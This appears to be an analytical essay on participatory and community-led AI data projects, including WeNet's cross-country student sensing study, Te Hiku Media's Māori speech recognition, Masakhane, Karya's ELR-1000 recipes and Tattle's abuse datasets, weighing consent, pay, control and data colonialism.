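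In *'No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility'*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) describe an Indigenous-led project in Australia that asked Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people what they thought of an "AI Elder" that could advise on cultural matters. Participants wanted to know whom it would speak for and answer to. An Elder's authority comes from relationships and obligations, which software does not have. Yet one participant's biggest fear was "that we get left behind", and that person wanted Indigenous people to help design AI. The project drew on 36 survey responses and group conversations with 22 people (Carlson and Worrell, *Relational Futures*).

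Some disagreements don't need to be settled. One person can use a translation app while her neighbour ignores it. But when an organisation publishes recordings or releases a model for anyone to copy, the decision applies to everyone and is hard to undo, so it seems reasonable to require wider agreement.

A few people in the Cherokee survey suggested that the tribe train its own small model and run it on its own servers. This may meet some of the majority's objections, since it would address the fear of losing the language to outside companies and a small model would use less energy. It would not satisfy respondents who find any AI teacher disrespectful.

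### What small samples can support

In the study from the Americas, 17 of the 22 participants (77%) reported no restrictions on sharing their language. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between 57% and 90%. The real uncertainty is larger because Mager and colleagues recruited through social media, project websites and their own contacts. Recruiting more people in the same way would not solve this problem. The Indonesian researchers could have reached 8,000 people through the same networks and still missed those who are not online.

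A small sample can disprove a sweeping claim. The Cherokee answers are enough to refute the general claim that Indigenous communities want AI in their languages, and Keskitalo's speech is enough to refute the opposite claim. Interviews also bring up problems that developers would not have thought to look for, such as the loss of a private language for meetings. But a sample can be too small even for these purposes. The "community feedback" in *Advancing Uto-Aztecan Language Technologies* (2025), a project on Comanche, comes from a single interview with a man to whom the language had not been passed down.

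Questions about hypothetical tools can also produce errors, because people tend to picture a tool that works. Pine warns that companies may demonstrate AI in English, although almost no AI technology yet works as well in any Indigenous language. A survey would be more informative if respondents first tried a prototype in their own language and saw its mistakes.

Even a well-designed survey cannot replace permission. The 22 respondents from the Americas gave their own opinions, so a developer who wants to record Quechua speakers still has to ask those speakers.

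## WeNet: a European project examines its own data collection

WeNet, the EU-funded platform for connecting people who differ, is a well-documented example of how researchers can ask people what they want and still build something else. This can happen because budgets, contracts and deadlines determine much of what a project does. Helm and colleagues examine their own project for signs of data colonialism in a 2022 abstract and the 2023 article that grew out of it. Four of the article's seven authors worked at the sites in Paraguay, India and Mexico.

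The self-examination began when an ethicist joined the project, after the team had made most of the important design decisions. The ethicist started a discussion of inequality between the partners, and about half of them joined in.

People who sat in the project's meetings know things that nobody could learn from the finished dataset, such as why an app for Danish students was in English. But they are judging their own work, and their explanations of why students did or didn't take part are partly guesses, since the article reports no interviews with students who refused.

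### What the students handed over

On its page *The Internet of US*, Idiap, a Swiss research institute that helped to analyse the data, describes using people's diversity as "the key" to WeNet. The platform needed detailed profiles to do this.

*Generalization and Personalization of Mobile Sensing-Based Mood Inference Models* (Meegahapola, Droz and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team collected the data. Students first filled in questionnaires about their background, personality, values, social relationships, shopping and exercise. Some of them then ran the I-Log app for four weeks, and the chat app came last. About 20 times a day, I-Log asked what they were doing (from a list of 34 activities), where they were, who they were with and how they felt. It also recorded the phone's location and nearby Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices every minute, and the app in use every six seconds.

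To use I-Log, students had to own a compatible Android phone and let the project release their data after anonymising it. Anonymising this kind of data is hard. *Complex Daily Activities, Country-Level Diversity, and Smartphone Sensing* (Assi, Kun and colleagues, 2023), which used the same data to predict what students were doing, cites a finding that four data points can identify 90% of people in credit-card records.

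### Who had the money and the final say

DevelopmentAid's *WeNet* (2020), an entry in a database of funded projects, lists the contract at €6,724,283 for four years from January 2019. The European pilots had full budgets, but the other sites' funding depended on agreements between the EU and each country, so it also varied among those sites.

India had no such agreement and received no money directly from the EU, though the University of Trento, which led the project, paid part of the costs. Paraguay received a little money for the pilot, and European partners shared some of their own university funds so that the team there could also do research. Mexico had an agreement, and local research institutions doubled the EU's money. The EU money that reached these sites generally paid for collecting data and travelling to meetings, but not for analysing the data.

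EU rules made the project's full members responsible for the quality and punctuality of the non-European partners' work. Those partners could take part in decisions only unofficially. The rules also required the project to analyse its effects on women, but not its effects on its partners in the Global South or their communities.

The project was also under pressure to grow. Its reviewers judged it partly by how many students took part and whether it could "scale up", although the team had built the chat app as a research tool, not a product. In July 2021 the project invited more institutions to join. The announcement on an online forum, *WeNet Open Call* (marta.albujar, 2021), lists "collecting further data" among its goals.

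Most of the development budget went to one European partner, which left too little to build a different app for each country. The Danish team, which coordinated the pilots, therefore chose a single chat app for students isolated during the pandemic. All the sites considered it relevant, and the non-European partners helped design it despite having little or no funding.

### How many students took part

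Helm and colleagues give the number of participants and invitations at three sites.

| Site | Survey | Phone sensing | Chat app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 1,546 of 13,403 (12%) | 28 of 193 (15%) | 22 of 193 (11%) |
| India | 5,061 of 21,653 (23%) | 151 of 350 (43%) | not given |
| Denmark | 491 of 2,843 (17%) | 24 of 46 (52%) | 34 of 46 (74%) |

For Mexico they give only the number 84, twice, without the number of invitations, so nobody can work out a response rate.

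Helm and colleagues describe participation in India as comparatively low. They suggest that the Indian team, unlike the funded European ones, had no money for incentives or for adapting the study to its students. Their figures don't clearly show that participation was comparatively low. Of the three sites, India had the highest response to the survey. Its rate for phone sensing was nine percentage points lower than Denmark's, but the Danish team invited only 46 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

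Other papers from the project fit the claim better. Meegahapola and colleagues had usable mood reports from only 39 Indian students, who sent an average of 109 each. The 24 Danes averaged 417, the 28 Paraguayans 348 and the 20 Mexicans 583. DataScientia, the project's data catalogue, lists 20 selected participants for India. The papers probably differ in how much data a student had to supply to be counted. If so, many Indian students started the sensing study and then gave up or answered rarely.

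It is less clear that money was the reason. Meegahapola and colleagues write that the team designed incentives for every country to motivate all participants equally. In Italy, for example, students who completed at least 85% of the diary entries got €20, and there were daily prizes. Their account contradicts the Indian team's statement that it could offer no incentives.

### Where the design did not fit

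The survey was designed around European student life. It included questions about moving away to study and about living arrangements, because these vary a lot among students in Europe. Paraguay has 58 universities for 7 million people, so students usually choose one nearby and live with their families. Most also have jobs and come to the university only for classes. Indian students found the housing questions confusing because most of them know only one or two of the options.

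Other assumptions caused trouble in Paraguay. Its academic year runs opposite to Europe's, which made the schedule difficult. Most people there speak Jopara, a mixture of Guarani and Spanish, so the project needed local experts to get the language right. Students avoid public transport because it is unsafe and unreliable, and look for safe parking near campus instead. The European partners agreed to a Paraguayan version of the questionnaire after the local team explained these differences.

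Denmark had a full budget, yet the design did not fit its students either. They found a question that offered only two genders outdated and offensive. They also found the app's messages urging them to cooperate overconfident and even insulting. The team chose English because the project could afford only one language per site and the university has many international students. The two supervisors, one Italian and one Hungarian, were used to working in English. Some Danes, however, felt discouraged from discussing personal matters in English, which was a serious flaw in an app for lonely students.

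The Danish complaints suggest that "Eurocentric", Helm and colleagues' term for the design, is too broad. The team had copied its recruitment process from another European site, but Danish students did not respond as students there had, because they were not used to long surveys and felt free to ignore a professor's request. The designers seem to have generalised from the universities they knew best, so their assumptions could fail for Danish students as well as for students outside Europe.

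In India the problem was partly timing. The request to install I-Log came when teaching was online and students were spending six or more hours a day at a computer. Some called the questions about their daily lives an "extra workload". Students who left the survey incomplete often skipped the questions about their department and housing. The Indian team took this as a sign of concern about privacy, as it did the emails asking whether the real purpose was surveillance.

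The EU's rules were one European standard that was probably welcome. They required the project to give Paraguayan students the same legal protection as Europeans, at a time when Paraguay had no data protection law.

### The study that Mexico designed

The Mexican team chose its own topic, obesity, for WeNet's first study in Mexico, which ran from September to December 2019. The team worked in San Luis Potosí, a city of 825,000 people, and recruited students through social media and workshops at two universities, with help from teachers and local journalists. It told students that the data would be used to document how their surroundings and circumstances affect what they eat, so that local health programmes could use the results.

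Helm and colleagues credit this local design with attracting many participants, and conclude that tailored studies may yield smaller but richer datasets. Their explanation for the turnout is plausible, since students cared about the topic, but the Mexican study also had twice the usual money and recruited face to face before the pandemic. When the team ran a study in June 2021 like those at the other sites, schools had been closed for over a year, everything happened online, and motivation suffered.

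The four sites differed in budget, topic, timing and exposure to the pandemic, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of local design. The participants also differed in age, averaging 30 in Denmark and 22 in Mongolia. A fairer test would be to invite half the students at one university to the standard study and the other half to a locally designed one, with the same payment for both.

The article also has no reports from the teams in Italy, Mongolia, China and Britain. Italy and Mongolia supplied two thirds of the students in the mood data. If Mongolian students took part in large numbers with little funding and a standard design, the reasons might not fit the explanation Helm and colleagues give for India.

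### Moving a model from one country to another

If people's habits are similar everywhere, a model built with Italian students should work in Paraguay, and there is less reason to collect data there. The WeNet data provides a rare test of this, because all the sites used the same app.

Assi and colleagues trained models to guess which of 12 activities, such as studying, eating or shopping, a student was doing. They used 216,254 reports from 637 students in Italy, Mongolia, Britain, Denmark and Paraguay. They calculated about 100 features, such as the number of steps or the time spent in social media apps, from the 20 minutes of phone data around each report.

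They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates studying as more likely at a random moment when a student was studying than at a random moment when a student was not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

Some signals meant different things in different places. Time spent in entertainment apps helped to show when European students were watching something, but not when Mongolian or Paraguayan students were. Using fitness apps indicated sport only in the European countries.

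The table compares models trained on data from the student's own country with models trained on data from the other four. For a "new" student, the model has trained on none of that student's data. For a "known" student, it has trained on 70% of the student's reports and predicts the rest.

| Country | New students, local model | New students, foreign model | Known students, local model | Known students, foreign model |
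|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Mongolia | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Britain | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Denmark | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Paraguay | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

Assi and colleagues found that models for known students did best when trained in one country, scoring 0.79 to 0.89, while a single model for all five countries scored about 0.71. When tested on new students, the Italian model scored 0.71 in Italy, 0.69 in Denmark and 0.67 in Britain, but only 0.62 in Mongolia and Paraguay. They conclude that models transfer better between countries that are close to each other.

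But for new students, the local models were no better than the Italian one in Mongolia, where both scored 0.62, and slightly worse in Paraguay, where the local model scored 0.59. The Italian model was trained on 116,170 reports and the Paraguayan one on 6,998, which may explain the difference in Paraguay. For a Paraguayan student who has just installed the app, the two models perform about the same, and neither performs very well.

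The big improvement came from having a student's own data. Local data also helped, but how much is uncertain, because Assi and colleagues discarded most of the data from the larger sites to give each country equal weight in the foreign models. The gap between local and foreign models is widest for Italy and Mongolia, which had the most reports.

Meegahapola and colleagues found a similar pattern for mood in 329,974 reports from 678 students in all eight countries. They tested how well models could tell negative moods from neutral or positive ones. With known students, models scored between 0.78 (China) and 0.98 (Mexico) in their own country, but averaged only 0.66 to 0.73 elsewhere. With new students, they were close to guessing even in their own country, scoring 0.41 to 0.62. The Mexican score is based on 20 people, and Meegahapola and colleagues warn that several countries had too few participants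 for strong conclusions.

Training a model on several countries from the same continent did not always improve its score. A model trained on the three European countries scored 0.89 with known students, better than the Italian (0.82) or Danish (0.83) model alone. A model for China, India and Mongolia scored 0.79, below the Mongolian model's 0.85. All the data came from students during a pandemic, when most were stuck at home, so their phones recorded less movement than usual.

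Researchers elsewhere in India have since reused the data. In *Evaluating Federated Learning for Cross-Country Mood Inference from Smartphone Sensing Data*, Kalpande, Shirke and Lone (2026) dropped Italy and Mongolia because of missing or corrupted sensor data and used the other six countries. In federated learning, each site trains a model on its own data and sends only the model's updated parameters to a central server, which combines them. Here, all the countries share the part of the model that handles signals available everywhere, and each country keeps a private part for the rest.

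Kalpande and colleagues' best version scored 0.744 for new students, while two standard federated methods scored between 0.49 and 0.52. This suggests that mood models can work for new people. It also matters to the dispute about colonialism, because a project that trained its models this way would not need to move raw data from Paraguay to Europe. However, they only simulated the arrangement, using data that WeNet had already pooled.

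These experiments give mixed support to the argument that developers need diverse data. They show real differences between countries, but a model improves most when it has data from the person using it. A platform designed to understand each user's daily life would still have to monitor each user, even if its developers recruited more participants from more countries.

### Including people without exposing them

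Matching people for their differences creates a problem even if the data is perfect. Helm, Michael and Schelenz (2021), in *Diversity by Design*, warn that promoting diversity carelessly can harm stigmatised or marginalised people. Suppose a gay student asks the platform for someone to talk to about coming out. If it looks for people unlike him, it may send his question to a hostile classmate. Sending it only to other gay students would be safer for him, but the platform would then be matching similar people, which WeNet set out to avoid.

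Helm, Michael and Schelenz want the platform to balance protection and inclusion. They start from Value Sensitive Design, a method in which designers work out whose values a system affects before they settle its technical details. They then try to write the ethical principles as formal arguments that a program can weigh against one another. For instance, the program might set aside the rule "prefer someone different" when a student has marked a question as sensitive. Their paper presents a research agenda and some first results, and they published a fuller version in 2022.

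A platform can apply such rules only if it can identify what is sensitive. It could infer from a student's data that he is gay, but that would itself be an intrusion. Letting students mark their own questions as sensitive avoids this, but relies on them to recognize the danger.

*The Theory, Practice, and Ethical Challenges of Designing a Diversity-Aware Platform* (2022) adds that such a platform is not automatically free from bias, and asks who should define its success. In WeNet's case the EU's reviewers had a large say, and they cared about size. A small platform would have done badly by that measure even if it had never exposed anyone.

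### The circle of extraction and paternalism

In their 2022 abstract, Helm and colleagues name two problems. "Data colonialism" is their term for the fact that European partners stored and operated valuable data from other countries. "Ethnocentric design" refers to the single design, developed from a European perspective, that the project used everywhere. In the 2023 article the second problem has become paternalism, and they connect the two in a "circle of extraction and paternalism", which works roughly as follows:

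1. Institutions in the Global North get the money and design the research, and partners in the Global South collect the data.
2. The data and the experience flow north, and little goes into local research capacity.
3. Northern institutions use what they have learned about people in the South to decide what is best for them.
4. The South remains dependent on the North, and the next project starts from the same position.

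The new term describes a different problem. A team can make a design less ethnocentric by rewriting it, as WeNet did with the Paraguayan questionnaire. But the Paraguayan team got its version because the European partners were sympathetic, and rewriting the questions did not change those partners' power to refuse.

### Whether the project avoided extraction

Helm and colleagues conclude that they largely avoided extraction, but that paternalism was "infinitely more difficult" to overcome. Their main evidence for the first claim is that partners from all the sites helped analyse the data and publish the results, although the EU did not pay the non-European partners for this work.

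The publications partly support this. *DiversityOne* (Busso, Bontempelli and colleagues, 2025), which presents the sensing dataset, has 26 authors, at least nine of whom worked at the Chinese, Indian, Mexican, Mongolian or Paraguayan sites. But in computing, the first and last authors usually get most of the credit, and researchers at European institutions hold both positions on that paper, the studies of activity and mood, and the critical article itself.

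Co-authorship also burdened the partners in the Global South, who did most of the co-design and analysis without pay, on top of their regular jobs. The European partners received all the official funding for research and design. The Indian team had too little money to use the data to study local questions, although Helm and colleagues say elsewhere in the article that India valued the standardised data for its research. If extraction means that control and most of the benefit go elsewhere, WeNet reduced extraction but did not avoid it.

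Helm and colleagues measure extraction between institutions, but the data came from students. Some Danish students wanted community members to share the data and work with it themselves. Helm and colleagues thought a group of users could perhaps maintain the data as a commons, but doubted that a project with fixed promises to the EU could organise one.

The team has since opened the dataset to other researchers. *DiversityOne Open Challenge* (Bontempelli, Busso and colleagues, 2025) invited researchers to explore it at a workshop because existing studies had "only scratched the surface". For a second workshop, DataScientia's *D1 @ UbiComp 2026* asks every paper to include a statement on its potential effects on society.

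Opening the data spreads the benefit beyond Europe, as the work by Kalpande and colleagues shows, but it doesn't give the students any more control. They agreed in 2020 to the release of anonymised data, but could not have known who would use it years later, or for what.

### Whether paternalism is the right word

Helm and colleagues use a definition of paternalism as deciding for others in the name of their good. WeNet came close to this when its consortium decided that isolated students needed a chat app and used it at every site. The app was meant for asking for and offering help, but students in Paraguay mostly just chatted.

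Most of the other decisions were made for practical reasons, not for anyone's good. The uniform survey made the data comparable, and the single language saved money. The partners in the Global South put up with these choices because they depended on the Europeans for funding and had no formal authority to change them. Vrousalis's idea of domination, power that comes from being free to withhold what someone needs, describes this relationship better than paternalism does.

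The remedy for paternalism is to listen more and assume less, which the European partners seem to have tried. But sympathetic partners cannot end a dependence that the funding rules create. Helm and colleagues recognise this when they ask the EU to change its rules so that money, authority and a say in the design are more evenly distributed. Their recommendations are therefore sounder than their label for the problem.

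### Many worlds instead of one standard

Helm and colleagues propose "pluriversal" design as an alternative to a single design. The idea draws on the Zapatistas, an Indigenous movement in southern Mexico, who called for a world where many worlds fit. The anthropologist Arturo Escobar developed it into an approach to design in which communities shape their own tools in keeping with their relationships and land. Helm and colleagues also cite the design theorist Tony Fry, who argues that design imposed from above takes possible futures away from people.

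A pluriversal project would have no single standard. Each site might write its own questions about student life, for example, and the teams would then look for questions that several sites had in common. This goes further than tolerance, which starts from one standard and allows exceptions, such as Paraguay's separate questionnaire.

WeNet gave its non-European sites more say in its third round of pilots, when they could choose their own uses for the app. The Paraguayan team considered a car-sharing service, which would have helped students who avoid buses. The project could not build one in the time left, so students used the app to tutor each other. The European partners had settled the software's design long before, so the Paraguayan team could choose only uses that the software already handled well.

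The main objection to pluriversal design is that it produces data that nobody can combine. Algorithms need large datasets, and if Paraguay studies transport while Mexico studies obesity, neither can train a good model or compare its results with other countries. Researchers in Paraguay and India gave this as a reason to value the standard survey, which let them do useful work with few resources. Requiring every site to design its own study could leave the poorest sites with the least useful data.

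In the model that Kalpande and colleagues built, countries share what they have in common and each keeps the rest for itself. A survey could make a similar compromise, with a short core of questions that all sites agree on and a longer part that each site writes. This is close to what Tsing's critics called "cosmolocal" scaling. It would cost more than a single questionnaire, and the sites would have to agree on the core before anyone built the software.

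The Mexican team had more money than the teams in India or Paraguay, its own research question and enthusiastic volunteers. But the app did not run on many of the students' phones, because its makers had already settled the technical requirements in Europe.

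## Projects led by language communities

The Mexican team in WeNet chose its own research question but had to use someone else's app. Some communities have also built the software. The best-known example is Te Hiku Media, the Māori broadcaster that objected to the use of Māori recordings in Whisper. In other projects, speakers make some of the decisions and an organisation or funder makes the rest.

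As with WeNet, most accounts of these projects come from people who work on them. These accounts can show that something is possible, but not how often similar efforts fail, because people rarely write about projects that run out of money in their first year.

### Te Hiku Media's speech recogniser

Te Hiku belongs to five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024). It has broadcast since 1990 and holds a large archive of elders' speech. Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022) describes how Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, who run the station, got the tribes' permission to put the archive online. They built their own hosting platform because they did not want to give Facebook or YouTube rights over the recordings.

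In 2016 Jones began a project to interview Māori speakers in their 90s, and he wanted transcripts so that learners could look up words as they listened. Few people knew the language well enough to write them, and software could do it only after being trained on transcripts that did not yet exist. To create this training data, Te Hiku wrote sentences that covered all the sounds of Māori and asked people to read them aloud, which even beginners could do. It offered $5,000 to the group that recorded the most, and dance troupes and canoe-racing teams competed. In ten days about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, totalling 310 hours.

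The prize works out at about $16 per hour of speech, and everyone outside the winning group was unpaid. On price alone, this looks worse than many commercial projects, but the contributors were not selling their recordings. Te Mihinga Komene, who recorded 4,000 phrases, said that Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings while contributors kept ownership of their own. Caleb Moses, a Māori data scientist who joined the project, thought only a Māori organisation could have done it. That is plausible, though no university has run the same contest for comparison.

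Engineers usually measure a speech recogniser by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct transcript

Te Hiku's first speech recognition model had an error rate of 14%, according to the abstract of a talk at the University of Cambridge. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the rate later fell from 27% to 10% as the training data grew from about 400 to 5,000 hours. The first model's 14% probably came from an easier test, since the later test uses interviews and meetings, in which people interrupt one another. More recent reports, such as NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, give an accuracy of 92% for Māori. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026)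 gives 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English.

### Deciding what counts as a good result

Te Hiku made its own test because the usual one, FLEURS, suited its purpose poorly. FLEURS consists of recordings of people reading Wikipedia sentences translated into many languages. In *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, Duncan, Leoni and colleagues found that the Māori part had only four speakers, two of them with poor pronunciation. One translator had used *taumaha*, which means physically or emotionally heavy, to describe heavy traffic. The 1,211 sentences included only 421 distinct ones.

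Te Hiku's speech transcription test, Te Taumata, has 37 speakers and 4,588 different sentences. Four of the speakers were born before 1930 and learned Māori in homes with little English. As the model got better at transcribing these elders, it got worse on FLEURS. It also lost a little accuracy on mixed speech and on younger people who had grown up speaking Māori. The team accepted these losses because the community cared most about the elders' way of speaking.

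Te Hiku's language specialists can also stop a release. Leoni and colleagues describe a new version that had a lower error rate than the last but no longer handled the local accent. Many speakers in the far north pronounce "wh" as "h", saying *hakarongo* for *whakarongo* ("listen"), though the spelling stays the same. The new version sometimes wrote *haka mua* for *whakamua* ("forward"), which makes no sense. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English it had added were the cause, since English words that start with an "h" sound are usually spelled with an "h". The problem went away after the team added about 90 hours of Māori with regional accents and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed speech.

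Comparing Te Hiku's system with those of large companies is harder. Duncan and colleagues ran Whisper and a Meta model on Te Taumata, but they keep the test private to protect the community's control of its data, so nobody else can repeat the comparison. ElevenLabs, which sells transcription, lists word error rates for Māori on the FLEURS test of 36.5% for Whisper large-v3, 42.3% for Google's Gemini Flash 2 and 15.6% for its own Scribe. These rates are not comparable with Te Hiku's 10%, which comes from a different test, and companies have since released newer models. But Te Hiku's model is much smaller, with 120 million parameters to Whisper's 1,550 million, so it needs far less computing power.

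Te Hiku's tool for teaching pronunciation has been tested more openly. Watson, Allen and colleagues (2023) compared its scores with those of trained markers for 304 people giving a *pepeha*, a short formal introduction. The scores were correlated, "albeit weakly". Jones and Mahelona, both of Te Hiku, co-wrote the paper reporting this weak result.

### Refusing companies and working with them

Jones and Mahelona did not want companies such as Duolingo to collect Māori speech and sell language lessons back to Māori. Te Hiku has also let go data scientists who, in Jones's words, "just want access to our data". In 2024, nine of the 11 people on its data science project were Indigenous.

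Outside developers can use Te Hiku's tools online under its licence. Te Hiku has also helped a researcher in the Cook Islands, whose language is related to Māori, build a speech recogniser with about 70% accuracy from only tens of hours of local speech. In 2024 Te Hiku itself accepted restrictions when RNZ, the public broadcaster, shared Māori recordings with it. Nobody could profit from the access or reuse the material beyond what they had agreed, and RNZ had to be able to see whether the tools handled dialects better.

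Language communities can still depend on large technology companies to get their tools onto people's phones. In 2017 a public campaign with Google gathered more than 67,000 place names for an app to teach their pronunciation, but Google then found that its voice platform could not recognise Māori, according to Waatea News (2022). Jones complained in Scoop (2024) that no proficient Māori speakers helped create the big companies' tools. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports a collaboration between Google and the Māori Language Commission, nine years after the first attempt, that should improve spoken place names.

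Other communities may find Te Hiku hard to copy. Māori resembles English in its alphabet and sounds, which helped the team adapt English-centred software, and New Zealand has about 71,000 highly proficient speakers. Jason Edward Lewis, who co-organises a network on Indigenous AI, told the Pulitzer Center's reporter that most communities are too small for such "happy accidents". Michael and Caroline Running Wolf are trying to build speech recognition for Makah, a language of the American Pacific Northwest. Makah has about a dozen speakers, and a single word can express a whole English sentence.

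Newer projects have also adopted the idea of keeping data within the community. In July 2026, Indigenous graduates of a seven-week course at Mila, an AI institute in Montréal, presented tools including a dental app that stores health data locally and a platform for schoolteachers. *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI* (2026) reports that they designed the tools to run inside the communities that would use them. These were pitches, so they show what the designers value but not whether the tools work. At the same event, the Navajo geneticist Krystal Tsosie argued that companies use Indigenous people's health data and sell the resulting treatments at prices those people cannot afford. She wants communities to set the research questions and keep the data on their ancestral lands.

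### Masakhane's volunteers

Masakhane (roughly "we build together" in isiZulu) is a network of African researchers that began in 2019. *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (Nekoto et al., 2020) describes its first translation work. Volunteers, some without formal training, picked a language, usually their own, found text with translations and trained a model using shared code. They produced benchmark results for more than 30 languages, and people judged the translations in about a third of them. Dozens of participants became co-authors, a form of credit that data workers seldom get.

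The volunteers chose the project's aim, but they had little choice of training text. Much of it came from Jehovah's Witnesses publications, which were the largest published set of translations for many African languages. A model trained mostly on religious texts will translate conversations at a clinic poorly.

Since then, researchers from the network have mostly built datasets and tests. MasakhaNER 2.0 (2022) presents data in 20 languages for finding the names of people and places in text. It reports that a model did this better in a new language, by 14 percentage points on average, when it was trained on a well-chosen related language instead of English. Marivate also points to a 2024 correction of four African languages in a widely used translation test. FLEURS takes its sentences from the same test, so speakers on two continents independently found faults in one resource.

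No score directly compares Masakhane's systems with the companies' latest ones. On AfroBench, a 2025 test of 64 African languages, the best commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 59%, according to Marivate. Newer models probably do better. Masakhane's work on tests may matter more than its translation systems, because it lets African researchers check a company's claim to support their languages.

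### A thousand recipes

*ELR-1000* (Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1,060 recipes collected by Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people in poor communities for digital work. In eastern India, 368 women and 26 men documented the recipes in ten languages, taking photographs as they cooked and adding text or spoken explanations later. Karya's team chose the topic, ran a pilot in which about 30 women each recorded a recipe, and then picked the languages. The team calls the languages endangered, a label that hardly fits Assamese, which has some 15 million speakers.

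Contributors received $8.68 per recipe, about $9,200 in total, and most sent two to five recipes. The team worried that a flat fee was unfair to those who recorded complicated dishes, but paying less for simple ones seemed disrespectful, so it kept the flat fee and only set a minimum number of steps. It preferred to recruit women, partly because household duties kept them at home and they had few other ways to earn money. Vrousalis's account of exploitation gives reason to worry about choosing people for their lack of alternatives. On a fair-price account, the fee should be compared with pay for other work, but Joshi and colleagues do not say how long a recipe took.

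The contributors had considerable freedom in how they described their food. Nearly two thirds of the recipe steps include speech, and some people wrote in Latin letters instead of the script that translation software expects. The recipes also revealed mistakes that a test made from English sentences would miss. Without background information, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated star fruit as bamboo shoot, and models replaced the silkworms in Bodo recipes with mushrooms or ordinary meat. Scores rose when the prompt included facts about the community and sample translations, but Gemini still mentioned a chopping board in a kitchen that would rarely have one.

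These results are limited because the team had translations for only three recipes per language. It also used two other AI models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, to score the translations, and people checked a sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came first, but Gemini 2.5 Pro may have favoured it because they belong to the same model family. Karya released the data under its own licence, but about 100 recipes per language are too few to train a good translator, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. The project paid the women and recorded their recipes, but it did not give them a tool in their language.

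### Tattle's workshops

Tattle, an Indian civic technology group, makes datasets that help software detect online abuse. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor, 2026) draws on 12 interviews by the first author, who also followed Tattle's work from April to December 2024. She helped run one of the projects, so she saw its problems first-hand but was not a detached observer.

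One dataset lists more than 650 slurs in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. The other consists of Hindi prompts for testing whether chatbots respond safely on hate and sex-related crimes. Tattle invited 23 social workers, journalists, psychologists and others to write the prompts in six 90-minute online workshops, and offered them counselling because the material was distressing. Contributors could change the categories as well as add entries to them. Those working on the slurs, for instance, asked for a new label for words that demean sex work as a profession.

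Tattle paid every participant 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the going rate in India. Fewer people came than it had budgeted for, so it shared the leftover money among them, which raised the rate to about 1,820 rupees. One former contributor still declined to take part because she wanted more. ML Commons, an industry and academic consortium, funded the project only as a pilot. Tattle concluded that funders would find its approach too expensive at a larger scale.

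Deciding what to do with the data was harder than paying for it. Tattle considered giving the slur list to social media companies, charging them for it, or refusing to share it. Most contributors thought Tattle should decide, and leaned towards giving the list away if that would protect even a few people. One called the arrangement unfair but said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option". Another wanted more control over the licence, and the question remains open. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues do not report whether the datasets made any system safer.

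### Participation as cover

Critics of participation in AI would see a pattern in who decided what.

| Project | Who set the aim | What contributors received | Who controls the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Hiku | Station owned by five tribes | A $5,000 prize for one group | Te Hiku, as guardian |
| Masakhane, 2020 | African researchers | Credit as authors | Nobody, as the work is open |
| ELR-1000 | Karya's team | $8.68 a recipe | Karya, through its licence |
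| Tattle's Hindi prompts | Tattle and its funder, with contributors choosing one of two topics | 1,200 rupees an hour plus a bonus | Not contributors |

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which a company consults people to make a finished plan look legitimate. They also noted that people already take part in AI on a huge scale, without credit or fair pay, when they label images or correct software. Asking a community to attend workshops can therefore add to its unpaid work. Meta's Trusted Partner programme, for example, relies on outside organisations to report harmful posts. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues recount that some of these partners reviewed the programme and found that they carried much of the burden and risk while Meta made no commitment to act.

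Birhane and colleagues argued in *Power to the People?* (2022) that including people is not the same as giving them power, and that companies can co-opt the language of participation. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), Delgado and colleagues studied published projects and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners, and found that most projects consulted people on limited questions and seldom let them decide whether to build the system. WeNet's partners had a similarly limited role when they could choose uses only for an app that already existed.

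ELR-1000 is open to this criticism because the women could decide how to describe a dish but not whether recipes were the right thing to collect. Tattle's contributors had more influence over content but almost none over the choice of funder. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues go further and conclude that including people who have suffered online abuse repairs nothing unless those people can also hold the companies to account.

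Te Hiku's language specialists had more power than consultation gives, since they blocked a release that looked better on paper. Unpaid work is less troubling when the people who do it keep control of the result, as Te Hiku's readers did through an organisation they trusted. Few of Tattle's contributors asked for a larger role. Some of the journalists among them had faced physical violence and did not regard online abuse as their main problem. Requiring them to sit on a data licensing committee would have demanded more of their time. Even so, an organisation should be slow to treat its contributors' willingness to leave decisions to it as approval.

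Marivate adds that too much worry can lead researchers to avoid these languages altogether. He recommends "slow AI", which in practice means building one carefully checked dataset that a community needs and owns.

### Too few people to check the work

Even a well-run project needs fluent speakers to write, label and judge text. Marivate describes an "annotation scarcity paradox", in which developers can now build models for a language faster than they can find people able to evaluate them. Evaluating a chatbot's answer takes more than literacy, because the evaluator has to know whether it is accurate, polite and natural in that culture. Early teams were small, and some had only one annotator per language, so those teams could not see where speakers would disagree.

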